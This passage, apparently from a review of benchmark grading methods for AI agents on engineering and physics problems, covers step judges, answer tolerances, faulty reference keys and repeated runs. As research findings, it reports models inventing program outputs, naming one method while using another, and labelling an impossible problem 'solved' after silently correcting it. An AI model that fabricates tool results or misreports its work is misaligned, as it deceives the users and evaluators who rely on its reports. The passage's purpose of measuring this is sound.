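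TRACE found a clear difference between two real agents with similar answer scores. Llama-3.3-70B scored 37.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0%, but Llama's efficiency was 77.8% and Qwen's was 90.3%, and all four judges put Qwen ahead. However, a high step score can also mean that an agent did very little. Mistral-7B had an answer score of 1.5%, but the judges found almost no hallucination because it usually stopped when it could not continue.

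Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination would cause problems in engineering. It counts knowledge from the model's memory as unsupported if it does not appear in the evidence bank. That makes sense when an agent is supposed to look facts up, but read strictly, it would count it as a hallucination when an agent remembers that the deflection of a cantilever is PL³/(3EI).

### Eight stages of an engineering solution

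Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, designed a grader specifically for engineering. Their benchmark, EngVQA, has 696 problems with diagrams, covering thermodynamics, dynamics, mechanics of materials, fluid mechanics, and heat and mass transfer. The models have no tools and must write their solutions under eight headings, from the type of problem to the final answer.

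The grader, EngJudge, sends each of these stages to an LLM judge along with a reference solution. The model's solution may use a different method from the reference. Every stage starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. In one thermodynamics problem, a model overlooked the stops that limit a piston's movement in the diagram. It treated the whole compression as constant-pressure, although the volume is constant once the piston reaches the stops. This error in reading the diagram carried into the later calculations.

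EngJudge accounts for such inheritance by lowering the score of each stage that depends on a faulty one:

S = Y × (average S of the stages it depends on)/10

Y is the stage's own score and S is its score after the adjustment. If a calculation is flawless but depends only on a choice of equations that scored 5, it also scores 5. Wasiq and colleagues based the links between stages partly on a pilot study of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors. Wrong equations and arithmetic errors often occurred together, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.75. Errors in reading the diagram made up 55% of the errors on bending problems, which is why that step needs its own stage.

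The grader averages the eight adjusted scores and subtracts 2 points for each missing stage. Three more judge calls check whether the solution answers every part of the question, is concise, and is physically possible, and each can reduce the total. Grading one solution therefore takes 11 judge calls, and grading one model on the whole benchmark takes 7,656, while a program that compares final answers with reference numbers needs no judge calls.

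Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.87 out of 10 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.67, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. A solution can lose up to half its score for wordiness alone, so some of the lost marks were not for bad engineering. Without the three checks on the whole solution, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have scored 4.75.

The choice of judge and procedure mattered even more. Wasiq and colleagues also had each judge score all eight stages in a single call, without the detailed penalties. These are the results for the solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash:

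| Procedure | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Qwen3-VL-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all eight stages | 8.00 | 8.86 |
| EngJudge | 2.87 | 0.95 |

The same solutions can therefore look excellent or nearly worthless depending on how they are graded. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the high scores to the leniency of judges that do all the grading in one call. That may be right, but it does not explain why one judge gave three times as many points as the other under EngJudge. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Qwen3-VL-8B in all four comparisons, so the ranking of these two models is more trustworthy than any of the scores.

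Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge and human graders, with an average difference of 0.67 points. This is much weaker evidence than it seems. Nine engineering students reviewed four solutions each, but instead of scoring them, they rated EngJudge's score on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high". Wasiq and colleagues then created a human score by moving EngJudge's up or down by at most 2 points.

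This procedure almost guaranteed that the two sets of scores would agree. Even if the students had chosen their responses at random, the correlation would have been about 0.9, assuming the automatic scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. The students considered the score about right in 49% of cases, which is a more useful result. They had also marked each stage as correct or incorrect before they saw EngJudge's verdict, and comparing the verdicts with those marks would have been a fairer test.

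### The misread drawing, stage by stage

On the beam problem, a grader of this kind would trace the error to its source. The table applies EngJudge's penalties to the agent that read the length as 2.05 m. For simplicity, it treats each step as depending only on the one before: reading the drawing, choosing equations, doing the algebra and giving the answer. EngJudge itself uses more links between steps.

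| Stage | What the judge would find | Own score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem characterization | Correctly identifies a cantilever in bending | 10 | 10 |
| Assumptions | Elastic behaviour, own weight ignored | 10 | 10 |
| Visual interpretation | Length misread by 2.5% | 6 | 6 |
| Equation selection | Correct formulas | 10 | 6 |
| Logical reasoning | Sound | 10 | 10 |
| Algebraic accuracy | Correct for a length of 2.05 m | 10 | 6 |
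| Physical interpretation | Stress far below yield | 10 | 10 |
| Final answer | Deflection 7.7% too high, other results within 5% | 6 | 3.6 |
| Average | | 9.0 | 7.7 |

The final answer loses 4 points because EngJudge treats an error between 5% and 10% as moderate. The table also classes the misreading as moderate. A more lenient judge could call it minor, since the rubric allows this for misreadings with negligible effects. The adjusted average would then be 8.6.

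The source of the error is easiest to see in the stages' own scores, where only the reading of the drawing and the final answer fall below 10. The adjustment is useful for an overall grade, but it makes the choice of equations look faulty too, although the agent chose the right ones.

The agent that used the formula for a beam supported at both ends would get full marks for reading the drawing. It would lose 7 points for its choice of equation, because EngJudge counts wrong boundary conditions as a major error, and another 7 for its final answer. Its adjusted average would be 7.1, only 0.6 points below the other agent's, although its deflection is 16 times too small and the other agent's is about 8% too large. The stage scores separate the two agents much better than the adjusted average does.

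Other step scores would be less informative. SPL would be 0 for both agents, and TRACE would probably miss the misreading because it happens before there are any tool results to compare it with. EngJudge can catch it because the judge has the reference solution and does not have to rely on its own reading of the drawing.

### Written reasoning and recorded actions

EngJudge and StepSTEM grade what a model writes, which may not be how it reached its answer. A model could remember the result of a similar beam problem and then write a plausible derivation. The eight headings in EngVQA may encourage this, since a model has to write something about its assumptions whether or not they affected its answer. A written calculation is still useful to an engineer, who can check it without knowing how its author thought of it. But a score for the text measures the quality of the explanation and is weaker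 evidence of how the model will behave on the next problem.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) responds to this objection by leaving private reasoning ungraded. It applies fixed rules to the record of what the agent searched for, opened and cited, so the same record always gets the same score. The rules state what the agent has to check and which sources it may use, but they don't prescribe a sequence of steps.

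Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about the records of a simulated company. One question was whether anyone had created a certain page in the company's document system. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and said it did not exist. Flynt gave two LLM judges the question and the agent's explanation, but not the correct answer or the record of tool calls. Kimi-K2.6 scored the response 0.90, ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85, and both judged the reasoning persuasive. GroundEval gave the answer 0 and the search 0.27, because the agent had missed most of the places it was supposed to check.

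This case shows how easily good prose can mislead a judge. It is not an argument against judging only the final answer, because the answer was wrong and a simple comparison with the reference would also have marked it wrong.

GroundEval is more useful when an agent gives a correct answer that its evidence doesn't support. One of Flynt's examples asks whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent might answer yes on the basis of a report from 12 March. Even if the answer is correct, the later report isn't evidence of what the employee could have known on 5 March. In engineering, an agent could similarly take a dimension from an outdated drawing and be right only because nobody had changed that dimension since.

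The combined score includes a penalty for breaking such rules:

score = (wₐA + wₜT) × (1 − v)²

A and T are the scores for the answer and the trajectory, wₐ and wₜ are their weights, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls break the rules. If half the calls break the rules, the agent keeps a quarter of its marks. For questions about whether something exists, Flynt gives the trajectory 70% of the weight, because an agent could guess the answer without searching.

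*AgentMercury* (2026) applies a similar approach to simulated business tasks. Where possible, its grader checks the contents of a database after the run instead of having a model judge the run. Because the same actions always have the same effects, researchers can replay a run and score it again.

Both systems deal with office work, but fixed rules could also catch the misread beam drawing. The agent sends its program to the code interpreter, so the length it used is recorded. A rule could compare that length with 2.0 m at almost no cost and without a judge. It would have to accept 2,000 if the agent worked in millimetres.

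The rule would have nothing to check if the agent did the calculation without a tool. As Flynt acknowledges, GroundEval also misses any evidence in the agent's prompt, which would normally include the drawing. The record would show that the agent used the wrong length, but not whether it misread the drawing or mistyped the number. Someone also has to write the rules in advance. GroundEval drafts them from an earlier run, and if the agent in that run skipped a necessary check, the rules will omit it unless a human reviewer notices.

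## How often the answer check is wrong

Comparing a final answer with a reference is easy, but the result can be wrong. The tolerance can be loose enough to accept a wrong answer, the check can mark a correct answer wrong, an LLM judge can misjudge the answer, or the reference answer can be wrong. Much of the evidence on these errors comes from models working without tools, but an agent's final answer goes through the same kind of check.

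### Mistakes that fit within the tolerance

Nusrat (2026) used *MedPhysBench* to measure which mistakes a tolerance can hide. The benchmark covers medical physicists' calculations for radiation treatment and imaging, such as the dose from a beam or the thickness of a shielding wall. Ten programs generate the problems from random numbers and compute the reference answers.

To set the tolerances, Nusrat estimated how far a correct solution could be from the reference because of rounding alone. A program randomly changed each decimal input by up to 0.05%, repeated this 20 times and recorded the largest change in the answer. Nusrat ran this on 300 problems of each type and level, took the change that 99% of them stayed within, and added the error from rounding the final answer. The tolerance was the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covered the total. For beam calibration, the two parts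 were 0.25% and 0.05%, so the tolerance was 0.5%. For radioactive decay, they were 0.82% and 0.5%, so it was 2%. Most problem types got 1%, as would the deflection of the steel beam if the answer had three significant figures.

Nusrat then listed 97 mistakes a physicist could make. Some can occur at several levels of difficulty, which gave 180 combinations of mistake and level. For each combination, a program computed the wrong answer on 500 sets of numbers and counted how often the check rejected it. The check rejected every wrong answer in 107 combinations. In the 146 combinations where the mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the check rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. In the 26 where the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected at most 48%.

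The table gives some results for the hardest level.

| Mistake | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a distance correction when calculating how much radiation the machine should deliver | 100% |
| Calibrating a pulsed beam with the formula for a continuous one | 44% |
| Taking the nearest value from a calibration table instead of interpolating | 2% |
| Leaving out the polarity correction in a calibration | 0% |
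| Leaving out the electrometer correction in a calibration | 0% |

One of the published calibration problems shows why the check never caught the last two. The instrument that measures the beam reads 15.202 nanocoulombs at its normal voltage and 15.270 at the opposite voltage. The polarity correction is the average of the two readings divided by the first, or 1.0022. The correction for the electrometer, which measures the charge, is 0.9984. Leaving out the polarity correction changes the dose by 0.22%, and leaving out the electrometer correction changes it by 0.16%, both within the tolerance of 0.5%. Leaving out both changes it by 0.06%, because the two corrections act in opposite directions.

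A tighter tolerance would not solve this. Catching both omissions would require a tolerance below 0.16%, which could reject correct answers because rounding alone can move them by about 0.3%. The check can confirm that the dose is close to the reference, but not that the physicist or the model followed the calibration protocol.

These percentages show what the check can detect, not how often models make the mistakes. Some models did make mistakes that the check missed. In October 2026, seven of GPT-6 Luna's answers to the 20 hardest calibration problems passed, but four of the seven contained the same two errors. The model used the formula for a continuous beam, which makes the dose too low, and a value for the beam's quality that makes the dose too high. The two errors offset each other closely enough for the answers to pass. Even counting all seven, the score is unimpressive, because the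 correct results vary so little that a program giving the same number every time would pass 29% of these problems.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's main error was larger. It left out the distance correction in 19 of 20 problems, which made the radiation setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high and could give patients too much radiation. The 1% tolerance caught this. Of the model's 38 failures across the benchmark, 21 would have passed with the 5% tolerance that SciAgentBench uses. Its score would have risen from 93.7% to about 97%, and much of this systematic error would have gone undetected.

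### Correct answers that the check rejects

A grader can also misread a correct answer and mark it wrong. An early version of the MedPhysBench grader rejected "2.956 mm Al", where "Al" just means that the filter is aluminium. Nusrat found such faults by tracing failed answers by hand before the main test.

In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check the grader's verdicts. EngTrace has 150 templates, programs that generate engineering problems with full solutions. The current version of the study tests 11 models, including several from 2026, on 15 versions of each problem. The answer check accepts a number within 0.2% of the reference, or one that differs from it by no more than one unit in the last digit that either number shows. Under the second rule, a coarsely rounded answer from the model can be off by at most 1%. The check ignores signs and tries common unit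 conversions.

For five of the problem templates that ask for a formula, the check compares the model's formula with the reference formula at several values. Gull and colleagues report the check's precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that experts also consider correct, so it falls when the check accepts wrong answers. Recall is the share of correct answers that the check accepts, so it falls when the check rejects correct ones.

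On 264 verdicts, the answer check had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.990. But Gull and colleagues had used the same verdicts to settle the check's rule, and a rule usually does better on the cases used to develop it. On 30 expert readings of other answers, precision was still 1.000, but recall was 0.840, with 21 of 25 correct answers accepted. Because this sample is small, the true recall could be several points higher or lower.

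In a wider review, two experts read each of 144 verdicts on answers of all kinds from the five strongest models, giving 288 readings.

| Verdict of the check | Readings | Experts: correct | Experts: partly correct | Experts: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 166 | 160 | 0 | 6 |
| Partly correct | 36 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Incorrect | 86 | 8 | 3 | 75 |

The experts confirmed only a quarter of the "partly correct" verdicts. In one they did not confirm, the reference answer was the signal cos(15πn/8) and the model gave cos(πn/8). The two are equal for every whole number n, because 15π/8 is 2π − π/8 and cos(−x) = cos(x), but for this template the check only looked for the numbers in the reference formula. Other correct answers lost marks because the model wrote a power of ten once for a whole vector, or added a remark after a label such as "laminar". The check also rejected correct lists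 when the last number in the model's answer was an index.

The check also sometimes accepted answers it should have rejected. It accepted 3.44 minutes for customers' average time in a queue, although the exact value, 3.4475, rounds to 3.45. It also accepted numbers that the model had assigned to the wrong quantity, as the SciAgentBench grader did when a model swapped the two loads on the truss.

A "correct" verdict was more reliable than an "incorrect" one, but strong models get so many more "correct" verdicts that wrong passes can still outnumber wrong failures. At the rates in the table, a model that passes 97 of 100 problems would have three or four wrong passes and, on average, fewer than one wrong failure. But all six disputed passes in the review were over the last digit, so most engineers would not worry about them.

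Gull and colleagues also regraded every answer after changing one part of the rule at a time.

| Model | Score as published | If the sign must match | If rounding instructions in the question are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 94.2% | 97.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
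| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 79.3% | 82.4% |

Requiring the right sign would move GLM-5.3-Flash from fourth place to sixth and Muse Glimmer 30B from sixth to third. A different sign can reflect a harmless convention or a real mistake, so neither requiring the right sign nor ignoring it is correct for every problem.

Rounding affects the scores of the best models most. The check marked 126 answers from the top five models incorrect, and 38 of these were within 0.2% of the reference but did not have the digits that the question required. Missing answers can affect a score even more. GLM-5.3 came seventh, partly because 99 of its responses reached the length limit and were empty. It would have come first if the score had counted only readable answers.

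EngTrace checks a model's steps by counting how many of the known intermediate values appear in them and recomputing the written arithmetic. These checks flagged at least one faulty calculation in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers, and experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on.

### Language models as judges

A judge that has the reference answer only needs to decide whether two answers agree. Gull and colleagues gave a model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a similar task. When their program could not find an intermediate value in a solution, the model received the correct value and decided whether the solution reached it. Experts confirmed 83 of the 98 cases where the model said yes (85%) and 75 of the 96 where it said no (78%). These were the difficult cases left over from automatic matching, so a judge should do better on ordinary final answers.

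Judging an answer is much harder without a reference. Nusrat gave models the inputs of a medical physics problem and a colleague's final result, and asked whether the result was correct. Half of the results contained a deliberate mistake.

| Model as judge (October 2026) | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 4% |
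| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90% | 85% |

All six models rejected at least 90% of the wrong results, so they differed mainly in how many correct results they rejected. If an agent solved 80 of 100 problems and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged its answers with these error rates, the agent would score about 72% instead of 80%.

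The test also overstates the judges' accuracy, because 85% of the mistakes changed the result by at least 5%. A simple rule that rejected unusually large or small results, without any calculation, caught 37% of the mistakes. Nusrat therefore ran another test on 20 problems, in which every wrong result came from the same subtle mistake, leaving out the distance correction. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 20 wrong results. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted six of them, although it had applied the correction every time it solved the problems itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, because it made the same mistake in its own calculations.

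Shared misconceptions are a serious problem for benchmarks in which one model judges another, because the judge will pass the wrong answer and fail the right one. Agreement between several judges, such as the roughly 96% on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, would not reveal the error. A reference answer removes most of this risk if the judge uses it. The judge in FEABench did not have this protection when it accepted COMSOL's default temperature as a solution.

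### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect comparison can misgrade an answer if the reference is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects, has drawn the most scrutiny. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's physics questions, all of which required multi-step reasoning and had no answer options, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 problems would therefore score about 84%.

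Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to a power of the number of load cycles it can survive. The solver had to choose the maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumed 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. With a typical exponent of −0.1, the two choices give stresses that differ by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26%, which is more than any reasonable tolerance.

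Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts checked each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions concerned the wording of the question or the worked solution, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. A question could be classed as uncertain just because the reviewers lacked the expertise to judge it.

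On the revised exam, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those questions explain the whole gain, they make up about 18% to 33% of the exam. However, Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used models' answers as part of their evidence, so the corrections may lean slightly towards answers that models tend to give.

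A 2025 audit by Andrew White and three colleagues estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong. An expert-checked subset of 149 questions in these subjects is now a separate benchmark.

The problem affects more than one exam. Nusrat cites an audit that flagged 27.3% of the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of clinical calculations, as probably wrong. Language models had helped produce the reference answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two errors among the 25 multiple-choice answers in the key to a high school statistics exam. The review covered only questions where at most one of the tested models matched the key, so it could have missed wrong answers in the key that several models also gave.

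Some datasets now use models to produce the reference answers as well as the questions. *SciResearcher* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated scientific calculation problems, mainly to train an agent. Models wrote five programs to solve each problem, and the most common result became the reference answer, subject to a further check by a model. *SciResearcher* discarded problems as too easy if all five programs agreed, so the programs had disagreed on every problem that remained. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 45.1% of these problems right, but without an expert audit we can't tell how many of its failures were due to wrong reference answers.

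Computing the reference answers with carefully written code is safer, but the code can still apply the wrong rule. Nusrat compared two programs on 60,000 MedPhysBench problems, and their answers agreed almost exactly. But both programs followed the same written specification, which departed from the official report on radiation shielding in one rule and left another choice open. Nusrat discovered this only by reading the report after the tests. The four best models had nine answers marked wrong in total, four of which followed the report.

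Expert review catches more of these errors. In EngTrace, all 150 templates passed automatic checks of their arithmetic, and three LLM judges approved 147 after revisions. At least two of the three experts in the field then rejected 15 of those 147. Gull and colleagues needed six rounds of review before every expert approved every template. The experts also rejected all the faulty templates that the researchers had planted to test them.

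Faulty reference answers cause a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model never matches one of them. If the model solves 60% of the sound problems, the faulty answers cause about 12% of its failures. If it solves 98%, they cause about 72%. A researcher who wants to know what a high-scoring model still can't do should therefore check the reference answers first.

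### Chance and repeated runs

A score also depends on luck. Benchmarks with several runs per task often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. A stricter measure is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds in 70% of independent runs, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% and pass^3 is 0.7³ = 34.3%.

The first number is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer among several attempts, for example by testing each design in a simulator, and the second to someone who has to rely on every result.

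These formulas are accurate for a single problem with a known success rate, but they can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark's average score. On the 149 expert-checked biology and chemistry questions, Zheng and colleagues' agent scored 19.5% with one attempt and 31.5% with three. If every question had been equally difficult, the three-attempt score would have been about 48%. Some questions were probably almost impossible for the agent, so more attempts at them helped little.

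Nusrat found a similar pattern after running five models on MedPhysBench twice. GPT-6 Luna scored about 93% in both runs, failing 39 of 600 problems in the first and 45 in the second. It failed 20 problems in both runs, compared with about three expected if failures were spread at random. But roughly half of its failures in the first run did not recur, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. All five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower in the second run, so small differences between models in a single run mean little.

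EngTrace tests consistency by changing the numbers in a problem instead of repeating it exactly. Muse Glimmer 30B and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 96.9% overall, but Muse Glimmer 30B solved all 15 versions of 80.7% of the problems, while GPT-5.4 mini did so for only 72.0%, because its errors were spread over more types of problem.

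## Whether a correct answer shows sound work

Even an answer check that makes no mistakes can pass unsound work, because an agent can reach the right number through faulty steps. Researchers who grade the steps regard a correct answer as weak evidence of how an agent will do on the next problem. Those who grade only answers argue that better problems, new numbers and repeated runs can expose bad work without anyone reading the steps. The faulty calculations that EngTrace found behind correct answers suggest that unsound work is common enough to matter.

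### How a correct answer can mislead

| Cause | On the beam problem | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a known problem | The agent remembers 2.5 mm from a textbook | The same problem with new numbers |
| Guessing | It picks 2.5 mm from four options | Removing the options, or running the problem several times |
| Errors that cancel | It reads both the length and the depth 5% too large | Asking for a second result that depends on the dimensions differently |
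| A stated result that the tools did not produce | It writes that its program returned 2.5 mm but never ran the program | Running the program and grading its output |

A guess can succeed even without options, as COMSOL's default temperature did in FEABench.

Cancelling errors are the hardest of these to catch. The beam's deflection is 4PL³/(Ebh³), so length and depth affect it only through their ratio. An agent that reads both dimensions as 5% too large, at 2.10 m and 105 mm, still gets the correct deflection of exactly 2.5 mm. Changing the dimensions in the problem would not expose the mistake if the agent misread both new values in the same proportion. Asking for the maximum stress, 6PL/(bh²), could expose it, because the agent's answer would be 4.8% too low, at 17.86 MPa. A 1% tolerance would reject that value, but a 5% tolerance would accept it.

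Other errors cancel out only for certain inputs, as GPT-6 Luna's did in MedPhysBench. The model failed most of the hardest calibration problems, so varying the numbers was enough to give it a low score.

### Running the model's calculation

Ran and colleagues built AtmosCoder-Bench to keep invented results out of the score. It has 436 atmospheric science problems from textbooks. Between March and August 2026, they tested nine models on it in 16 configurations, each a model with extended reasoning switched on or off. Each model had to write its solution as a Python function. The harness ran the function and graded what it returned, so anything the model wrote about the result did not affect the score.

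They then searched the responses of eight configurations for claims that a program had run. Two of the eight, ClimateGPT-13B and ClimateGPT-70B, were climate models from outside the main ranking. Experts confirmed that ten of these claims were fabricated. Eight came from the climate models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. None came from GPT-5.5, the strongest model searched. The rate is ten in about 21,000 responses if every configuration answered each problem three times with code and three times in prose. The true rate may be higher, because the search looked only for certain wording and left out the models' hidden reasoning.

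In one of the ten, ClimateGPT-70B's answer included an imaginary grading session with a result of 1,500,000. The answer passed because the model's program returned the correct value, 0.000005, but a grader that read the text would have marked the program wrong.

The opposite case, where unsound work gets a correct answer, is more worrying. Ran and colleagues found one in the published examples of an older benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench. A model described running code to find how fast water could soak into soil after two hours, and reported 3.87. Its code would have given about 4.63. The invented number matched the correct option, so the grader marked the answer correct.

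These findings do not depend on the 5% tolerance, because they concern whether a program ran. The tolerance matters when a model names one method but uses another. One problem is to calculate how far downwind people can smell a gas from a chimney, using Turner's coefficients. Of 23 prose answers that used Briggs's coefficients instead, 21 named Turner's as the set used. Briggs's coefficients give about 0.470 km, which is 14% below the reference answer of 0.545 km. A 5% or 10% tolerance rejects that result, but a 20% tolerance would accept it despite the false description of the method.

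A formula can also reduce the effect of a large mistake on the answer. In another problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a program with a comment that correctly described a heat flux as an average over a layer of air, but the program used it as the flux at the ground, which is twice as large. The formula takes the cube root of the flux, so halving the flux lowered the answer by only 21% (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), from 3.53 to 2.80 m/s.

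Invented results probably inflate ordinary scores only slightly. For the six main configurations tested both ways, scores with code and scores with answers stated in prose differed by no more than about three percentage points. Answer options made a much larger difference. Ran and colleagues gave models AtmosSci-Bench questions with and without the options. The table covers the 480 questions left after they excluded those with faulty templates.

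| Model | Chose an option | Wrote a program, 5% tolerance | Gap after correcting for guessing, 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 96.5% | 78.3% | 15.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 90.0% | 57.7% | 26.7 points |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 85.8% | 66.0% | 12.1 points |

With four options, the correction for guessing turns a score p into (p − ¼)/(1 − ¼). It lowers GPT-5.5's 85.8% to 81.1%, still well above the 69.0% the model scored with a program and the wider tolerance. In their responses, models often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option, sometimes stating that their own result was not on the list, which may explain the gap. Removing the options exposes these errors without the need to grade steps.

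### New numbers and changed conditions

To test for recall, Ran and colleagues made five versions of each of 346 problems, using new numbers. A model that had memorised the textbook answers should have done worse on these versions. The largest drop was 2.9 points, for Qwen-3.5-9B with reasoning, and no drop was statistically significant. The test could easily miss a memory advantage smaller than about two points.

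They also checked whether wrong answers to the new versions matched the answer to the original problem, which happened in 173 of 10,430 failures. In one case, twelve models returned the original answer, 680.5, when the new answer was 741.3. The two differ by 8.2%, so the old answer would have passed with a 10% tolerance. Changing the numbers in a problem can therefore reveal recall only if the new answer is well outside the tolerance.

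A model can also remember a standard method and apply it where it does not work. For 67 problems, Ran and colleagues changed one condition so that the usual method would give an answer that was off by at least 13%, and typically by 65%. In one problem, two balls, each 4 cm across, start with their centres 8 cm apart on a frictionless surface at latitude 43° north. They are pushed straight at each other, and the model must find how fast they have to move to just miss.

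Because the Earth rotates, each ball curves to the right along a circle of radius R = v/f, where v is its speed and f is 9.95 × 10⁻⁵ per second at this latitude. The balls just miss if each one stays 2 cm from the midpoint between them. The centre of each circle is √(0.04² + R²) metres from the midpoint, so:

√(0.04² + R²) − R = 0.02, which gives R = 0.03 m and v = 2.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s

The usual shortcut assumes that the balls are closest when they draw level at the midpoint. Each must then drift sideways by 2 cm while travelling 4 cm:

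0.04²/(2R) = 0.02, which gives R = 0.04 m and v = 3.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s

The shortcut works well enough for small balls that barely curve, but these balls are so large that they would touch before the midpoint. The nine configurations gave the shortcut's answer in 18 of 27 runs, and seven of them gave it at least once.

Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning failed 36% of the altered versions of problems it had originally solved. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with reasoning, failed only 3%. The 3% figure is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 changes and each altered problem entered the set only if a leading model had solved it. Many of Qwen's correct answers did not show that it knew when its method applied, but changing the problem was enough to reveal this.

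### Problems with no solution

An agent should also notice when a problem describes an impossible situation. Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version in each pair has a solution, and the other changes a given value or assumption so that the situation cannot exist, for example by putting more load on a beam than it can carry without collapsing. The models worked from text alone, without tools, and had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve".

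The problems combine effects that textbooks usually treat separately. Yang and Wang listed the likely shortcuts for each type of problem and kept a problem only if every main shortcut missed at least one requested result by more than 10%. One type involves a slightly curved strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps to the other side when pushed in the middle. In a trial version, a common simplification predicted the snapping force to within 0.3% but was off by 68% on the bending moment at the clamp. The shortcut would have passed if the problem had asked only for the force, and it would have earned points under partial credit.

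They set the tolerance according to how strongly a result depends on the inputs:

κ = the largest percentage change in the result for a 1% change in any one input

tolerance = the larger of 1% and κ/1,000

The formula for the steel beam's deflection contains cubes, so κ is about 3 and the tolerance would stay at 1%. Problems with κ above 50 were left out, which kept every tolerance at or below 5%, half the minimum error that a shortcut had to produce. Two independent solution methods also had to agree on every reference answer to within one part in a million.

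The results below are from September 2026. The last column covers only pairs in which the model solved the valid version.

| Model | Valid versions solved, of 30 | Impossible versions of those problems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.8's 25 correct answers were therefore weak evidence of whether it would notice an impossible problem. Models that solved more problems did not always reject more impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and rejected 7 of the 30 impossible problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

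Models sometimes noticed the flaw in an impossible problem but did not reject it. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave 90 replies to impossible problems, and 12 of those replies did not reject the problem. In all 12, the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it went on to solve a corrected problem but reported the original as "solved". In a typical case, a beam rests on ground that can push up on it but cannot hold it down. The loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge reading and gave the results for a beam that lifts.

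An engineer reading the reply would see what the model had done, but a program that read only the structured answer would miss it in five of the 11 cases, because the correction appeared only in the prose. Eight of the 12 missed rejections involved this kind of beam, so they may reflect one type of flaw more than engineering problems in general. Language models classified the replies, and no human expert checked their classifications.

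The answer format had a large effect on how many impossible problems the models rejected. When Yang and Wang repeated the test about a day later, Claude Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30, after rejecting 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs. It rejected all 30 when they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With the new format, Claude Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 9 to 30, but it solved fewer of the valid versions, 19 instead of 24.

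A model can also correctly reject an impossible problem for an unsound reason. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. It also rejected 14 valid problems for the same reason, so the paired design exposed the unsound rejections without step-by-step grading.

### Evidence that agents ignore

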